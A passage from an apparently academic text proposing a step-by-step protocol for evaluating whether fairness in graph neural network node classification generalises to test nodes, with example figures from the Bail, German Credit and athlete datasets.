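The following protocol would make it possible to see whether fairness carried over to the test nodes.

1. Identify the data. List the numbers of nodes and edges, explain how the count treats edges, and specify the sensitive attribute. For the training, validation and test sets, give the number of people with each combination of group and label. These counts also show when a gap depends on only a few dozen people.

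2. Say whose sensitive attributes the method used, and at which stage. If it used those of the test nodes, add results with these attributes hidden.

3. Choose one selection rule before the experiment and apply it to every method. It should exclude nearly constant predictions, for example with a limit on the false positive rate, and it should never use the test nodes.

4. Vary both the split and the seed, and use the same splits for every method so that some of the chance variation cancels in comparisons. The number of splits should depend on the size of the test groups. On German Credit, about 30 splits would bring the standard error of the average signed gap down to one point, while a single split may be enough for a graph with thousands of test nodes in each group.

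5. Report the signed training, test and whole-graph gaps of the same final model, with the approval rate of each group and a confidence interval for each average. Also report how much the test gap varies between splits. If the average test gap is close to zero and varies no more than chance would predict, the method's fairness has carried over to nodes from the same graph. If the training gap averages zero but the test gap averages five points in favour of men, fairness overfitting is a likely cause. An interval calculated from repeated splits describes only this graph, because every split reuses the same people.

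6. Include a constant predictor and a model without the graph. On Bail, the ordinary neural network of Qian and colleagues had an accuracy of 88.1% and a parity gap of 0.8 points. FairGNN had an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap of 7.3 points, so ignoring the edges did more for parity than the fairness method did, and it was more accurate too.

7. Give the parity gap of the true labels. Qian and colleagues built a network of professional athletes in which the task is to predict each player's sport and race is the sensitive attribute. An ordinary graph network had a parity gap of 81 points, which looks extremely unfair, but a model that got every player right would have a gap of 85.5. Its equal opportunity gap was only 3.5 points.
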